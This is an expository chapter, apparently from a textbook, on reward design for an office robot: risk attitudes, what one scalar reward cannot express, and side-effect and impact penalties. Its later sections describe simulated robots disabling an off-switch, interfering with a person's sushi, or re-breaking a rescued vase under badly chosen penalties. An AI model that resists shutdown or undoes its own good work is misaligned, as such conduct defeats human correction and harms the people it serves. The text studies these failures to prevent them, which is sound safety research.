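The result also depends on two assumptions that people in many offices would reject. The first is that delay carries no penalty, so the robot loses nothing by never bringing the mail. With a discount factor of 0.9 per day, it would deliver both the parcel and the mail every day. The second is that the replacement robot, whose price the model includes, never makes a delivery. If it started work the next morning, a failure would no longer forfeit the following days' rewards, V would drop out of the condition, and all three deliveries would be worthwhile from the first day.

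### When the average is enough

The best argument for risk-neutral planning is that the chance of ending up worse off shrinks as the choice is repeated. In a single attempt, trying the coffee, worth 4, does worse than the mail 70% of the time. Over 100 independent choices, always trying the coffee earns 120 points on average and falls below the mail's 100 about 11% of the time. Over 1,000 choices, it earns 1,200 on average, and the chance of earning less than the mail's 1,000 is below one in a thousand. A user who receives coffee and mail every day for years has little reason to give up average reward to avoid a single failed delivery.

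Exponential utility ignores this effect. Under it, the value of independent gambles is the sum of their separate values, so at β = 0.5 a thousand coffee attempts are worth 600 and the robot chooses the mail every time, earning 200 fewer points on average. CVaR accounts for repetition if the designer applies it to the total. The worst tenth of runs with a thousand coffee attempts averages about 1,100 points, more than the mail earns. But if the robot applies CVaR at the same level to each choice separately, it chooses the mail every time.

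Repetition does not protect against a loss that ends the series. Koenig (1997), in *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information*, notes that people tend not to minimize average cost when they will make a decision only once. For example, they buy insurance even though the premium is usually much higher than the average loss it covers. An owner of one robot cannot treat falls as a regular expense the way an owner of 10,000 robots can.

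The probabilities of rare losses are also hard to measure. If a robot makes 1,000 trips without a fall, the designer can rule out only fall rates above about 0.3% per trip, at the usual 95% confidence level. If the robot is worth 20,000 points, the expected loss could therefore be anything from almost nothing to about 60 points per trip, which equals the penalty for 20 stages of waiting for coffee.

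A risk-averse formula does not remove this difficulty. Suppose the chance of a fall is known to be one in 10,000, so the expected loss is 2 points per trip. Under exponential utility, the equivalent sure loss is 6.4 points at β = 0.0001 and about 10,800 at β = 0.001. A designer who chose β based on how the user feels about late coffee would not know which of these losses they had selected.

Expected reward is therefore a sensible default for coffee and mail, with a separate limit for deadlines that matter. For falls and similar losses, a designer should either state the acceptable probability directly or set a penalty that includes the value of the robot's lost future work. Boutilier and colleagues mention a standard of this kind, in which the robot must be sufficiently likely to reach its goal and almost certain to avoid "disastrous" states. Whether a designer could build such caution into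 the reward is a separate question, as is caution about a reward that may be wrong.

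## What a single reward function cannot express

According to Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, every goal or purpose amounts to maximizing the expected sum of one reward signal. If this is true, a designer can always find a single reward that produces strict priorities, limits or caution about risk. Otherwise, some instructions need a different kind of model.

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) argues that maximizing reward is sufficient to explain all intelligence. It holds that a single reward can represent weighted objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk, and that a general method for maximizing it will also solve problems that other researchers treat separately. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply that a single reward is only a special case, a list of rewards with one entry. They add that a robot that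 learns a separate value for each objective can adapt quickly when the user's priorities change. A robot that has only ever received the sum has no record of how much of it came from coffee and how much from mail. Keeping the rewards separate therefore helps with learning, but it does not settle whether a single reward could have expressed the original goal.

### Two meanings of "express"

A designer might only want a reward function that makes the right policy optimal. Such a function exists for any deterministic policy, meaning one that never chooses at random. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that the designer can give +1 for the action the policy prescribes and −1 for every other action. This is little help in practice, because the designer has to know the policy before writing the reward.

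Some tasks fail even this weak standard. Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a reward can only determine which actions are best in each state, and every way of choosing among those actions is then equally good. For example, no reward selects only the mixed policy that was best under the limit of five stages. Any reward that makes that policy best also makes "always coffee first" and "always mail first" best.

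The same difficulty affects sets of acceptable policies. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that may move in any direction as long as it always moves in the same one. In the office, where the five locations form a ring, the robot could always go clockwise or always go counterclockwise. A reward that makes both policies best makes both moves best in every location, so a robot that shuttles back and forth between two rooms also gets the maximum reward.

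Abel and colleagues tested how often no single reward function can express a set of acceptable policies. They drew 200 random sets for each setting of a small environment, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share that had one fell as the policies in a set became less alike. Their algorithm finds a suitable reward or establishes that none exists, but the designer must first list the acceptable policies. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that several rewards together can specify any set of deterministic policies.

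Skalse and Abate mostly use a stricter standard, that the reward must rank all policies as the designer would. They argue that a robot with a complicated task rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank the imperfect policies correctly. Value iteration finds the best policy for the office robot's 400 states, so the reward there often only has to get the best policy right.

### Several objectives

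Suppose that each objective i has its own reward Rᵢ and expected discounted return Jᵢ, all with the same discount factor, and that the designer ranks policies by some rule that depends only on J₁, …, Jₖ. Skalse and Abate prove that a single reward can produce this ranking if and only if a weighted sum of the original rewards does:

R(s, a) = w₁R₁(s, a) + … + wₖRₖ(s, a)

The proof uses the state-action frequencies x(s, a) from the linear programme for constrained MDPs, with each stage t now multiplied by γᵗ.

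1. Every return is a linear function of the frequencies, since Jᵢ = Σ x(s, a)Rᵢ(s, a). The same holds for the return J of the single reward R.
2. Two policies with the same J₁, …, Jₖ tie under the designer's rule, so they must also have the same J.
3. Take a policy that gives every action a positive probability. Its frequencies can shift slightly in any direction that the balance conditions allow. If a shift leaves J₁, …, Jₖ unchanged, it must leave J unchanged too.
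4. A linear function that stays constant whenever k others do is a weighted sum of those k functions, plus a constant. The constant does not affect the ranking.

In their own proof, Skalse and Abate start step 3 from an arbitrary policy. This fails if the policy never takes some action, because it cannot take that action less often. Starting from a policy that uses every action fixes this.

No single reward function can reproduce the full ranking of policies when objectives have strict priorities, when one objective has a limit, or when policies are compared by the objective on which they do worst. The exceptions are trivial cases, such as a limit that every policy meets.

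#### How large a weight would have to be

Strict priority shows the difference between the two standards. In the morning backlog, let coffee come before mail and mail before tidiness, and compare two plans:

| Plan | Stages with coffee request open | Stages with mail undelivered | Degree-stages of mess |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: coffee, tidying, mail | 4.33 | 10.33 | 14.67 |
| B: coffee, mail, tidying, but mail first with a small probability ε | 4.33 + 2ε | 6.33 − 4.33ε | 18.67 |

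Under strict priority, plan A ranks higher however small ε is, because the coffee arrives slightly sooner. With weights of 2 for mail and 1 for mess, a weighted sum gives the same ranking only if the coffee weight is above 4.33 + 2/ε. This threshold is about 204 for ε = 0.01 and 2,004 for ε = 0.001, so no finite weight is large enough for every ε.

A finite weight is enough if the reward function only has to reproduce the best policy, because a finite MDP has finitely many deterministic policies. In the backlog example, any coffee weight above 4.33 worked. With two objectives, let g be the smallest nonzero difference between any two of these policies on the higher-priority objective, and D the largest difference on the lower-priority one. Any weight above D/g on the higher-priority objective ranks all the deterministic policies in strict priority order, and so selects the best one.

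The result that a single reward function cannot express strict priority between tasks depends on policies that choose actions at random. It matters for robots that learn, because they usually try random actions during training. Vamplew and colleagues say that a single number cannot represent a strict priority (lexicographic) order. This is true of the full ranking, but a single reward function can still specify the best policy in one finite model.

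### Aversion to risk

Skalse and Abate prove that a designer cannot build risk aversion into the reward by making the new return a curved function of the old one, such as exponential utility. The result holds if the discount factor is at least 0.5 and the new reward has to work for every conceivable sequence of states and actions. Under these conditions, if two rewards rank all those sequences in the same order, one return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. The new return can therefore only be a straight-line function of the old one, which leaves the robot risk-neutral.

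If a robot makes two coffee deliveries worth 4 points each, the first adds 0.86 to the utility 1 − exp(−0.5G), where G is the undiscounted return, and the second adds only 0.12. A reward that depends only on the current state and action must be the same for both deliveries, unless the state records that one has already been made.

This theorem is about ranking single runs, so it does not rule out a reward that makes the right policy optimal in a particular case. In the earlier choice between a sure 1 for mail and a 0.3 chance of 4 for coffee, the designer can make the robot choose the mail by lowering the coffee reward to 3, but this would distort other choices.

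### What the robot could still do

Some instructions, such as "never enter a state from which the charger cannot be reached", concern what the robot could do, whether or not it ever does it. Suppose the robot shuts itself in the lab at noon and cannot get out to the charger, and the user switches it off at five. The robot broke the instruction even though its battery never ran out.

Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal, after the philosophical term for facts about what is possible or necessary. A modal reward R◇(s, a, τ) depends on the transition probabilities τ as well as on the state and action. In any one environment, the designer can insert the known τ to get an ordinary reward that ranks all policies as the modal reward does. But no single ordinary reward does this in every environment, unless τ makes no difference to the ranking.

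Suppose two offices differ only in the lab door, which opens from the inside in the first office but not in the second. The instruction forbids the robot from entering the lab in the second office, where it would be trapped, but not in the first. A single reward function either penalizes entering the lab in both offices or in neither, so it is wrong for one of them. Abel and colleagues similarly prove that, for the tasks they study, a suitable reward function may exist for each of several environments even though no single one suits them all.

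Skalse and Abate consider it inadequate to use a separate reward for each environment, because a learning robot does not know the environment in advance. This objection is weaker for a planner, which already has the transition probabilities. It can mark the states where the robot is at the charger, then mark every state with an action that might lead to a marked state, and repeat until nothing changes. The robot cannot reach the charger from the states that remain unmarked. If the state includes the battery level, the same search finds states in which the robot has too little charge to get back. The planner has to repeat the search whenever someone opens or closes a door.

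Skalse and Abate sketch a method for learning robots but do not test it. While learning its main task, the robot also learns a value V for reaching the place it must be able to return to. It then multiplies its ordinary reward by tanh V, which is 0 wherever return is impossible. This works if rewards are positive, but the office robot's rewards run from −9 to 0. Multiplying by 0 would cancel its penalties and make being trapped in the lab as good as having every job done. With rewards like these, the designer should instead penalize states with no way back.

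### Adding history to the state

Defenders of a single reward often reply that the state needs more information, and the earlier rule that mail must not wait more than ten minutes supports them. Suppose the user objects to every minute beyond the tenth. One letter that waits 20 minutes and two letters that wait 10 minutes each both give 20 one-minute stages with M true, so a reward based on M gives the same undiscounted total in both cases, although the user objects only to the first. If the state includes the age of the mail, the designer can penalize each minute after the tenth, and the return is still a sum of single-stage rewards.

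The robot needs the counter only while mail is waiting, so 2,400 of the 4,400 combinations can occur. A similar counter for coffee requests raises the total to 14,400. Recording the last five states in full would take 400⁵ combinations, or about ten trillion, so the designer has to know which part of the history matters.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, establish how far this reply can go. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between prospects, which are probability distributions over histories. A single reward, with a discount factor that may vary from step to step, can represent these preferences exactly when they satisfy five axioms:

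| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | The user prefers one of any two prospects or is indifferent between them. |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. |
| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same third prospect, in the same proportion, does not change which is better. |
| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. |
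| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step t before two futures multiplies the difference in value between them by a number γ(t) from 0 to 1. |

The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility. They guarantee a utility for every complete history, so the reward for each step can be the resulting change in utility. This reward may depend on everything that happened before. The fifth axiom allows a reward that depends only on the latest step. If a goal violates only the fifth axiom, a reward can therefore still express the full ranking when the state is enlarged, but not if the goal violates any of the other four.

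The mail rule violates only the fifth axiom. When a letter has just arrived, the user doesn't care whether the robot collects it now or in a minute. The fifth axiom would require the user to be just as indifferent after the letter has waited ten minutes.

#### Which goals this rescues

A single reward function can fully express a user's attitude to risk if the user ranks policies by the expected utility of the return. The state must include a running total of the original rewards, and the new reward at each stage is the resulting increase in utility. The same method works if the user ranks policies by the probability that the return reaches a fixed target.

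Measures such as CVaR and penalties on variance are harder to express as a reward because they violate independence. Suppose the user scores each prospect by its average minus its variance. A sure 0 scores 0, and so does an even chance of 0 or 2, since its average and variance are both 1. Under independence, an even mixture of these two prospects should tie with them, but it scores −0.25. Bowling and colleagues trace a similar variance example to the fifth axiom and propose a larger state. If the state includes a running total, some reward function makes the right policy optimal, but none reproduces the full ranking.

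A single reward can handle several objectives if the user judges each run separately, because the state can record the deliveries so far and the robot can receive the day's score at the end. If the user compares averages across runs, recording what happened within a run does not help. A strict priority among tasks also violates continuity, the condition that a small enough change to a mix of plans cannot reverse a strict preference. In the backlog example, "coffee, mail, tidying" ranks above plan A, but mixing in any share of "mail, coffee, tidying", however small, makes the mix rank below plan A.

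A limit on an average violates the independence axiom. If the request may stay open for at most five stages on average, "coffee first" is better than "mail first", which leaves it open for 6.33. Suppose each plan is instead used on only a quarter of mornings, with "coffee first" on the rest. The first mixture is still "coffee first" every time, but the second leaves the request open for an average of 4.83 stages, which is within the limit. The second is now preferred because it lowers the penalty for mail and mess from 31.3 to 29.2.

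Skalse and Abate suggest that a robot judged by its worst objective may need to remember how much of each reward it has collected. That is true when the user judges each run separately, but if the user judges averages across runs, the robot can choose actions randomly instead of relying on memory, because for any policy with memory there is a memoryless one with the same state-action frequencies.

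History does not help with modal tasks, because the robot may arrive at the lab door with exactly the same history in both offices. A feature recording whether the door opens from the inside would help, but that is a fact about the building that someone must still find out.

### Objectives with different discount factors

Skalse and Abate assume that all objectives share a discount factor. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, shows what can happen when they don't. At each stage, an agent chooses between play, with a reward of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.5, and work, with a reward of 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two discounted returns gives:

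| Plan | Total |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play once and then work. But at the next stage, the agent faces the same choice and again decides to play once before working. It therefore always plays, which is the worst of the four plans. An office robot could postpone tidying forever in the same way if its designer discounted coffee steeply and tidiness only slightly.

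Pitis proves that, in general, no reward on the original states can combine objectives with different discount factors and keep the agent preferring its original plan. The proof assumes that the combined preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and that two options are equally preferred whenever they are equally good under every objective. Under these assumptions, the combined objective must be a weighted sum of the individual objectives with fixed weights. For the agent to still prefer its original plan at later stages, the combined discount factor must also equal that of every objective, which is impossible when they differ.

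Letting the weights change over time fixes this. After each stage, the agent multiplies the weight of objective i by γᵢ/γ, where γᵢ is that objective's discount factor and γ is the combined discount factor. If γ is 0.9, the weight on work stays at 1 and the weight on play falls to 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56. Play is then worth about 0.28, less than the 0.3 for work, so the agent works from the second stage on. Tracking the weights adds one number per objective to the state. If the discount factors are fixed, the weights depend only on elapsed time, so adding the elapsed time to the state is enough.

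Vamplew and colleagues argue that an animal could not combine pain and hunger into one reward signal, because pain needs an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days. Pitis's repair suggests that different time scales do not by themselves rule out a single reward, provided the state includes the extra numbers that the repair adds.

The repaired agent keeps to its plan, but that plan reflects only its original preferences. After eight stages the weight on play is below 1%, and it never recovers, even if the user would still like some play on day 100. Pitis therefore proposes moving the weights partway back towards the user's current preferences at every stage. In a numerical example, those preferences shift over ten stages towards an occasional break. With a 5% correction per stage, the agent plays once, works for 23 stages and then takes a break every tenth stage. This plan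 is worth 3.163 by the agent's original preferences, compared with 3.200 for playing once and then working forever.

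## Side effects, priced and unpriced

A side effect is a change the robot causes that is not part of its task. It may do harm, good or neither. The designer may have penalized it, left it out of the reward, or left it out of the model altogether. Even a penalized side effect can lead to a surprising plan.

### A wet robot and an umbrella

Dearden and Boutilier give their coffee robot one of four rewards at each stage:

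| | Robot dry | Robot wet |
|---|---|---|
| User has coffee | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| User has no coffee | 0.2 | 0.0 |

The table amounts to a reward of 0.8 for every stage when the user has coffee, plus 0.2 for every stage when the robot is dry. Coffee therefore counts four times as much as staying dry, which might suggest that the robot should not spend time fetching an umbrella.

Suppose that it is raining, that every action succeeds, and that a robot moving without an umbrella always gets wet. The robot can leave the office, buy the coffee, return and deliver it in four actions, or fetch the umbrella first and take five. No action in the model dries the robot or takes the coffee away from the user, so both conditions last forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, the two plans lose:

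Fetching the umbrella (coffee one stage later): 0.9⁴ × 0.8 ≈ 0.52

Getting wet (every stage from the first move on): 0.2 × (0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 1.80

The robot should take the umbrella. But if the designer applies the 0.2 penalty only once, when the robot gets wet, then getting wet loses 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. This is less than the delay loses, so the robot goes without the umbrella. A single penalty makes the umbrella worthwhile only if the penalty divided by the coffee reward exceeds 0.9³ ≈ 0.73, and here the ratio is 0.25.

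The same choice arises for the coffee, which the designer can reward at every stage after delivery or only once:

| | Coffee rewarded at every stage (delay loses 0.52) | Coffee rewarded once, on delivery (delay loses 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for every wet stage (1.80) | umbrella | umbrella |
| Penalty once, on getting wet (0.18) | no umbrella | umbrella |

The robot goes without the umbrella only when the designer rewards coffee as a lasting condition but penalizes wetness as a single event. The numbers 0.8 and 0.2 are the same in all four cells.

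### Penalizing a condition or an event

The total penalty for a condition grows with the time the condition lasts. If the robot dried within one stage of coming indoors, it would lose only 0.49 in total from being wet, and the umbrella would no longer quite be worth fetching. For permanent harm, the designer can convert between a penalty per stage and a single penalty, but the conversion depends on the discount factor. A loss of 0.2 per stage forever equals a single penalty of 2 at γ = 0.9, or 20 at γ = 0.99.

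The choice between the two penalties also affects whether the robot has a reason to repair damage. If it loses points at every stage while the carpet is stained, it can prevent further losses by mopping. If it loses points only for the spill itself, it gains nothing by mopping. A penalty for stains also applies to those that visitors make, which suits a cleaning robot but could give a delivery robot a reason to keep people with full cups out of the lab.

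With a single penalty for getting wet, the robot takes the umbrella only if the discount factor γ is below about 0.63. Without the umbrella, it gets wet three stages before the coffee could arrive, so a lower discount factor shrinks the coffee reward more than the penalty. With a penalty at every wet stage, the robot takes the umbrella at any positive discount factor.

A designer can also judge wetness only at the end. *An Example of the SAM+ Algorithm for Learning Action Models* (Juba and Stern, 2022) uses a simplified version of the problem in which the goal is a user with coffee and a dry robot. Each move without an umbrella makes the robot wet with probability 0.9, so it has a 1% chance of staying dry on a round trip. A planner that maximizes the chance of reaching this goal will fetch the umbrella however long that takes. Juba and Stern point out that the goal concerns only the final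 state, but that the robot must stay dry throughout to reach it because no action can dry it. If the robot could dry itself with a towel in the office, it could get the hallway wet and still reach the goal.

Even a well-chosen penalty can fail to affect the plan when the planner approximates. Dearden and Boutilier's planner looks a fixed number of actions ahead and uses a simplified model to estimate the value of what follows. They suggest that this model might keep the feature for the user's coffee and ignore wetness. Suppose its estimates are exact for coffee and the reward is the original one. Looking four actions ahead, the planner counts only part of the loss from getting wet, 0.49, which is less than the 0.52 for the delay, so the robot leaves the umbrella behind. Looking five actions ahead, it counts 0.62 and the robot takes the umbrella.

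### Harms that nobody listed

Most side effects have no penalty because the designer never thought of them. In *Social Impact*, another section of the artint.info textbook, David Poole and Alan Mackworth describe a delivery robot that should not spill coffee on the carpet or run over cats. If the robot is rewarded only for speed, the best plan may involve both.

Suppose hurrying saves a robot one stage, worth 3 points, but drips coffee on the carpet with probability 0.2. With no penalty for drips, the robot will hurry every time. To stop it, the designer would need a penalty above 15 points for each drip, and that covers only the carpet. Poole and Mackworth argue that a robot can go wrong in too many ways for anyone to specify them all for each task.

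A general ban on harm would not work. A delivery robot may be unable to avoid running over ants outdoors, so if it were forbidden to kill any animal, it would never make a delivery there. The designer has to identify the kinds of harm the robot could cause and decide how much each one matters.

A harm is harder to account for when it is missing from the state as well as from the reward. If the model already records whether the carpet is stained, the designer only has to add a penalty. Otherwise the designer also has to add a feature for the stain, with probabilities for how each action changes it. Each yes-or-no feature doubles the number of states, so adding twenty to the office robot's model would turn 400 states into about 419 million.

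Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2021), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, define negative side effects as undesired effects that occur in addition to the intended ones when a system operates in the open world. They classify them by seven properties:

| Property | Possible values | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | mild to safety-critical | a drip on the carpet, or hot coffee on a person |
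| Reversibility | reversible or irreversible | a mark that a painter can cover, or a broken vase |
| Avoidability | avoidable or unavoidable | a puddle on one road, or puddles on every road |
| Frequency | common or rare | dirt on a rug, common only where rugs cover much of the floor |
| Stochasticity | certain or probabilistic | a scratch that happens only on some occasions when the robot slips |
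| Observability | full, partial or none | a scratch that the robot can or cannot detect |
| Exclusivity | prevents the task or does not | a jammed door, or a stain beside it |

A robot may be able to detect a scratch but lack the information that it is unwanted. Whether a side effect interferes with the task matters for testing. Designers usually notice one that stops the robot from finishing its task, but they can easily miss a stain that leaves the delivery time unchanged.

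A side effect can occur even when the reward is correct. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe self-driving cars in Boston that stopped for seagulls standing in the road. Users wanted the cars to avoid obstacles, but the software didn't include the fact that edging forward would startle the birds into moving. The developers later added it.

### A box, a rug and several kinds of feedback

If the designer cannot list the harms in advance, the robot may be able to learn about them after it starts work. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, tested this in a simulated room laid out as a 15 × 15 grid. A robot had to push a box to its destination as quickly as possible. Pushing it over a rug left dirt, but the robot's original model had no penalty for this. The study set the penalty at 5 for mild damage and 10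 for severe damage, and left out catastrophic harms.

The robot keeps its original reward, and a second reward for side effects ranks below it. Ranking the rewards avoids having to weigh minutes against the price of cleaning a rug. The robot may give up a limited amount of the original reward, called the slack, to reduce side effects. To find the smallest slack that avoids all side effects, the computer solves the task twice, once with all actions and once without those that cause side effects, and takes the difference between the two values. If moving the box takes 12 steps across the rug and 14 around it, the slack is 2, ignoring discounting. If the rug covers the whole floor, the second problem has no solution and the user has to choose the slack.

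That slack must apply to the whole route. Wray and colleagues limit the loss at each decision, and with the study's γ of 0.95, a slack of 2 would allow a loss of only 0.1 per decision. Turning aside to go around the rug loses both moves in one decision, so their limit would forbid the detour the slack was calculated for.

The method can also give up a lot of time for little benefit. In an example from the study, a slack of 25% of the task's value leaves a side-effect penalty of 3, and a slack of 50% removes it. The method would use the 50% slack, although many users would rather accept the remaining damage. The slack in the test problems was much smaller, typically within 15% of the expected task time.

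The robot learned the penalties from several sources:

| Source | What the robot receives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random queries | the exact penalty for randomly chosen states and actions | people find it hard to give exact numbers |
| Strict approval | a rejection of any action with a side effect | mild and severe damage look the same |
| Lenient approval | a rejection only of actions with severe side effects | the robot never learns about mild damage |
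| Corrections | a better action whenever it does something unacceptable | a person has to watch constantly |
| Demonstrations | complete examples of the task | the robot learns nothing about states outside the examples |
| Exploration | penalties from random actions, which it tries 10%, 50% or 90% of the time | the designer must put the penalties into a simulator first |

A statistical model then extended the results to situations the robot had not met. Corrections needed the fewest examples. Random queries and strict approval greatly reduced the damage after 500 of a maximum 7,000 queries. Demonstrations did not always help, even in larger numbers, because they gave the robot too few examples of harmful actions and no information about states the person never visited. The three rates of exploration gave similar results because they all mostly covered the area around the original route.

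The robot learned much less well when its state did not include the type of floor. It then received penalties for pushing the box in some places and none in others, with no way to tell the places apart. If 30% of its pushes were on a rug, each with a penalty of 5, it would learn an average penalty of 1.5 for pushing anywhere. Every route would look equally harmful per push, so the robot would have no reason to go around the rug. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) reduces the effort of giving feedback by asking for detailed answers only in the states where they are most useful, but even with more answers, a robot whose state leaves out the floor type could not tell rug from bare floor.

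Someone can change the room instead. Saisubramanian and colleagues tested a method in which a helper watches sample routes and chooses among 24 changes, such as covering the rug, removing it or moving a vase. The helper picks the change for which the reduction in damage minus the cost of the change is largest. Covering the rug has a cost of 0.2 per unit of area, half that of removing it. The robot's route stays the same because its model doesn't include the rug.

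After watching at most five routes, the helper found a change that avoided all the damage without slowing the robot. Learning from 500 pieces of feedback did not achieve this, but the robot in that comparison had no slack and could not detect the floor type. Changing the room may get in the way of other robots or later tasks, and the helper must be able to predict the robot's route.

### Penalties for impact in general

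Both of these methods need someone to notice the dirty rug. An impact penalty charges the robot for large changes to its surroundings without anyone having to say which changes are bad. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the reward with such a penalty as

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the reward for the task, s′ is a comparison state, d measures how far the actual state deviates from s′, and β is the weight of the penalty.

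Their measure uses reachability, R(x; y), which is how easily the robot can get from state x to state y. If N is the number of steps this takes, then R(x; y) is the highest expected value of γᵣᴺ under any policy, for a discount factor γᵣ. At γᵣ = 1, it is simply the highest probability of ever getting there. Relative reachability is the average loss of reachability over all states y:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ_y max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

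Suppose the office robot's model also records whether a vase is intact, and everything else is reversible. Breaking the vase makes half of the 800 states unreachable, so at γᵣ = 1 the measure is 0.5. An older measure depends only on whether the robot can return to the comparison state, so it is 1 for any irreversible change, whether the robot breaks one vase or a hundred.

Relative reachability does distinguish these cases, though not by much. Breaking k vases makes a fraction 1 − 0.5ᵏ of the states unreachable, which is 0.5 for one vase, 0.75 for two and 0.999 for ten. The next ninety vases add less than 0.001. A permanent scratch on the wall counts as much as a broken vase, since each is one yes-or-no feature.

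#### Eggs and vases

Krakovna and colleagues want to set the penalty weight β so that a robot walks around a vase instead of breaking it, but still breaks eggs to make an omelette. Sometimes no value of β does both. Suppose the omelette needs four eggs and is worth 50 points, and the robot must then carry it past a vase. Walking around the vase takes extra time, which loses the robot 2 points. Assume that each change is penalized once and that discounting is negligible.

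Breaking the eggs makes 15/16 of the states unreachable, so the robot cooks only if β is below about 53. Breaking the vase afterwards makes half of the remaining states unreachable, or 1/32 of the total, so the robot walks around the vase only if β is above 64. No value of β makes the robot both cook and avoid the vase, because its earlier irreversible actions leave so few reachable states that further damage adds little to the penalty. With three eggs, any value between 32 and 57 works. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value, perhaps using human feedback, which would again require information about what matters.

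#### Preserving what the robot could achieve

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace reachable states with a set of auxiliary rewards, which stand for other jobs the robot might have to do. Their method, attainable utility preservation, penalizes any action that changes how well the robot could do them:

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

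Qᵢ is the best value the robot could achieve for auxiliary reward i, ∅ means doing nothing for one stage, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Scale(s) is usually the sum of Qᵢ(s, ∅), so multiplying all the auxiliary rewards by ten does not change the penalty.

Suppose that after doing nothing the robot could earn 10 for keeping the vase intact, 8 for being at its charger and 6 for a tidy lab, for a total of 24. Breaking the vase changes these values to 0, 8 and 5, a total change of 11. At the paper's usual λ of 0.67, the penalty is 0.67 × 11/24 ≈ 0.31. Going around the vase lowers only the charger value, to 7.6, so the penalty is about 0.01.

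The auxiliary rewards don't have to resemble what the designer wants. In one test, as few as five random rewards prevented the side effect, presumably because damage that hinders one job often hinders many others. Turner and colleagues want the robot to avoid damage that would make a later correction useless, because they expect designers to correct a faulty reward after seeing the robot's mistakes.

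The penalty can also stop the robot from completing its task. In the tests, reaching the goal earned 1 point and ended the run, which reduced every auxiliary value to zero. The penalty for reaching the goal was then λ, so at any λ above 1 the robot never went there.

Neither method requires a list of harms, but both need a state that records what could be harmed. If the state leaves out the rug, dirtying the rug changes neither which states the robot can reach nor any auxiliary value. Saisubramanian and colleagues adapted relative reachability to their box problem. It did poorly with a learned model of side effects but much better with a perfect one, sometimes about as well as a robot that knew every penalty.

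### What the robot should compare with

An impact penalty also depends on the state used for comparison. If this is the state in which the robot started, the obvious choice, the robot has a reason to stop changes that people make. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrate this in a simulated restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Because the starting state can't be restored once the customer has eaten the sushi, the robot takes the dish off the belt, although it could reach its own goal just as quickly without doing so.

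Comparing with what would have happened if the robot had never acted removes its reason to stop the customer from eating the sushi, because the customer would have eaten it anyway. However, this comparison can lead the robot to undo its own good work. In a second test, a vase is about to fall off the end of a belt, and the robot earns 50 points for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing, so the robot is penalized at every remaining stage in which the vase is intact. It therefore collects its points and puts the vase back on the belt, where it breaks. If the robot earned enough points for every stage in which the vase was intact, instead of a single reward for the rescue, putting it back would lose more points than it saved in penalties.

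Stepwise inaction compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. After the rescue, doing nothing leaves the vase safe, so the robot has no penalty to avoid. This comparison can miss delayed damage, since a vase the robot has just put on a belt is still intact at the next stage. To catch such damage, the planner has to simulate several stages of inaction after each action and compare the results. Turner and colleagues describe a robot that can disable its off-switch two stages before shutdown. With an auxiliary reward of 1 for each stage the robot is on, looking only one stage ahead gives a penalty of 1. Looking far enough ahead to include the shutdown gives a penalty of 250 at their discount factor of 0.996.

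Doing nothing can also cause harm. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, which would crash if the driving system stopped acting. If the penalty is measured against inaction, spilling coffee in the car adds nothing to it, because the crash would have spilled the coffee too. Following the road would be a better baseline, but the designer would need to define a suitable default for every task.

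The designer must also decide whether to penalize only losses in what the robot can do, or any change. A penalty on losses does not discourage the robot from disabling its off-switch, because doing so leaves it able to do more than it could after shutdown. A penalty on every change does discourage this, but it also discourages improvements the user might welcome.

### Results in gridworlds

Turner and colleagues compared these choices in five gridworlds, small simulated rooms divided into squares. The robot had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to a person.

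| Method | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Rescued vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fails | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| Attainable utility, stepwise inaction | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| Same, compared with the starting state | passes | passes | fails | passes | fails |
| Same, compared with never acting | passes | passes | passes | fails | passes |
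| Same, penalizing only losses | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| Relative reachability, compared with never acting | passes | passes | fails | fails | passes |

A robot with no penalty passes the vase and pallet tests, so the penalties cause the failures there. Krakovna and colleagues found the same in their own tests, which scored the desired behaviour as 1 and the undesired behaviour as 0. Robots with no penalty scored 0.98 with the vase and 0.8 with the sushi, while robots whose penalty used an unsuitable comparison state scored 0. Relative reachability with stepwise inaction did well in all three of their main tests.

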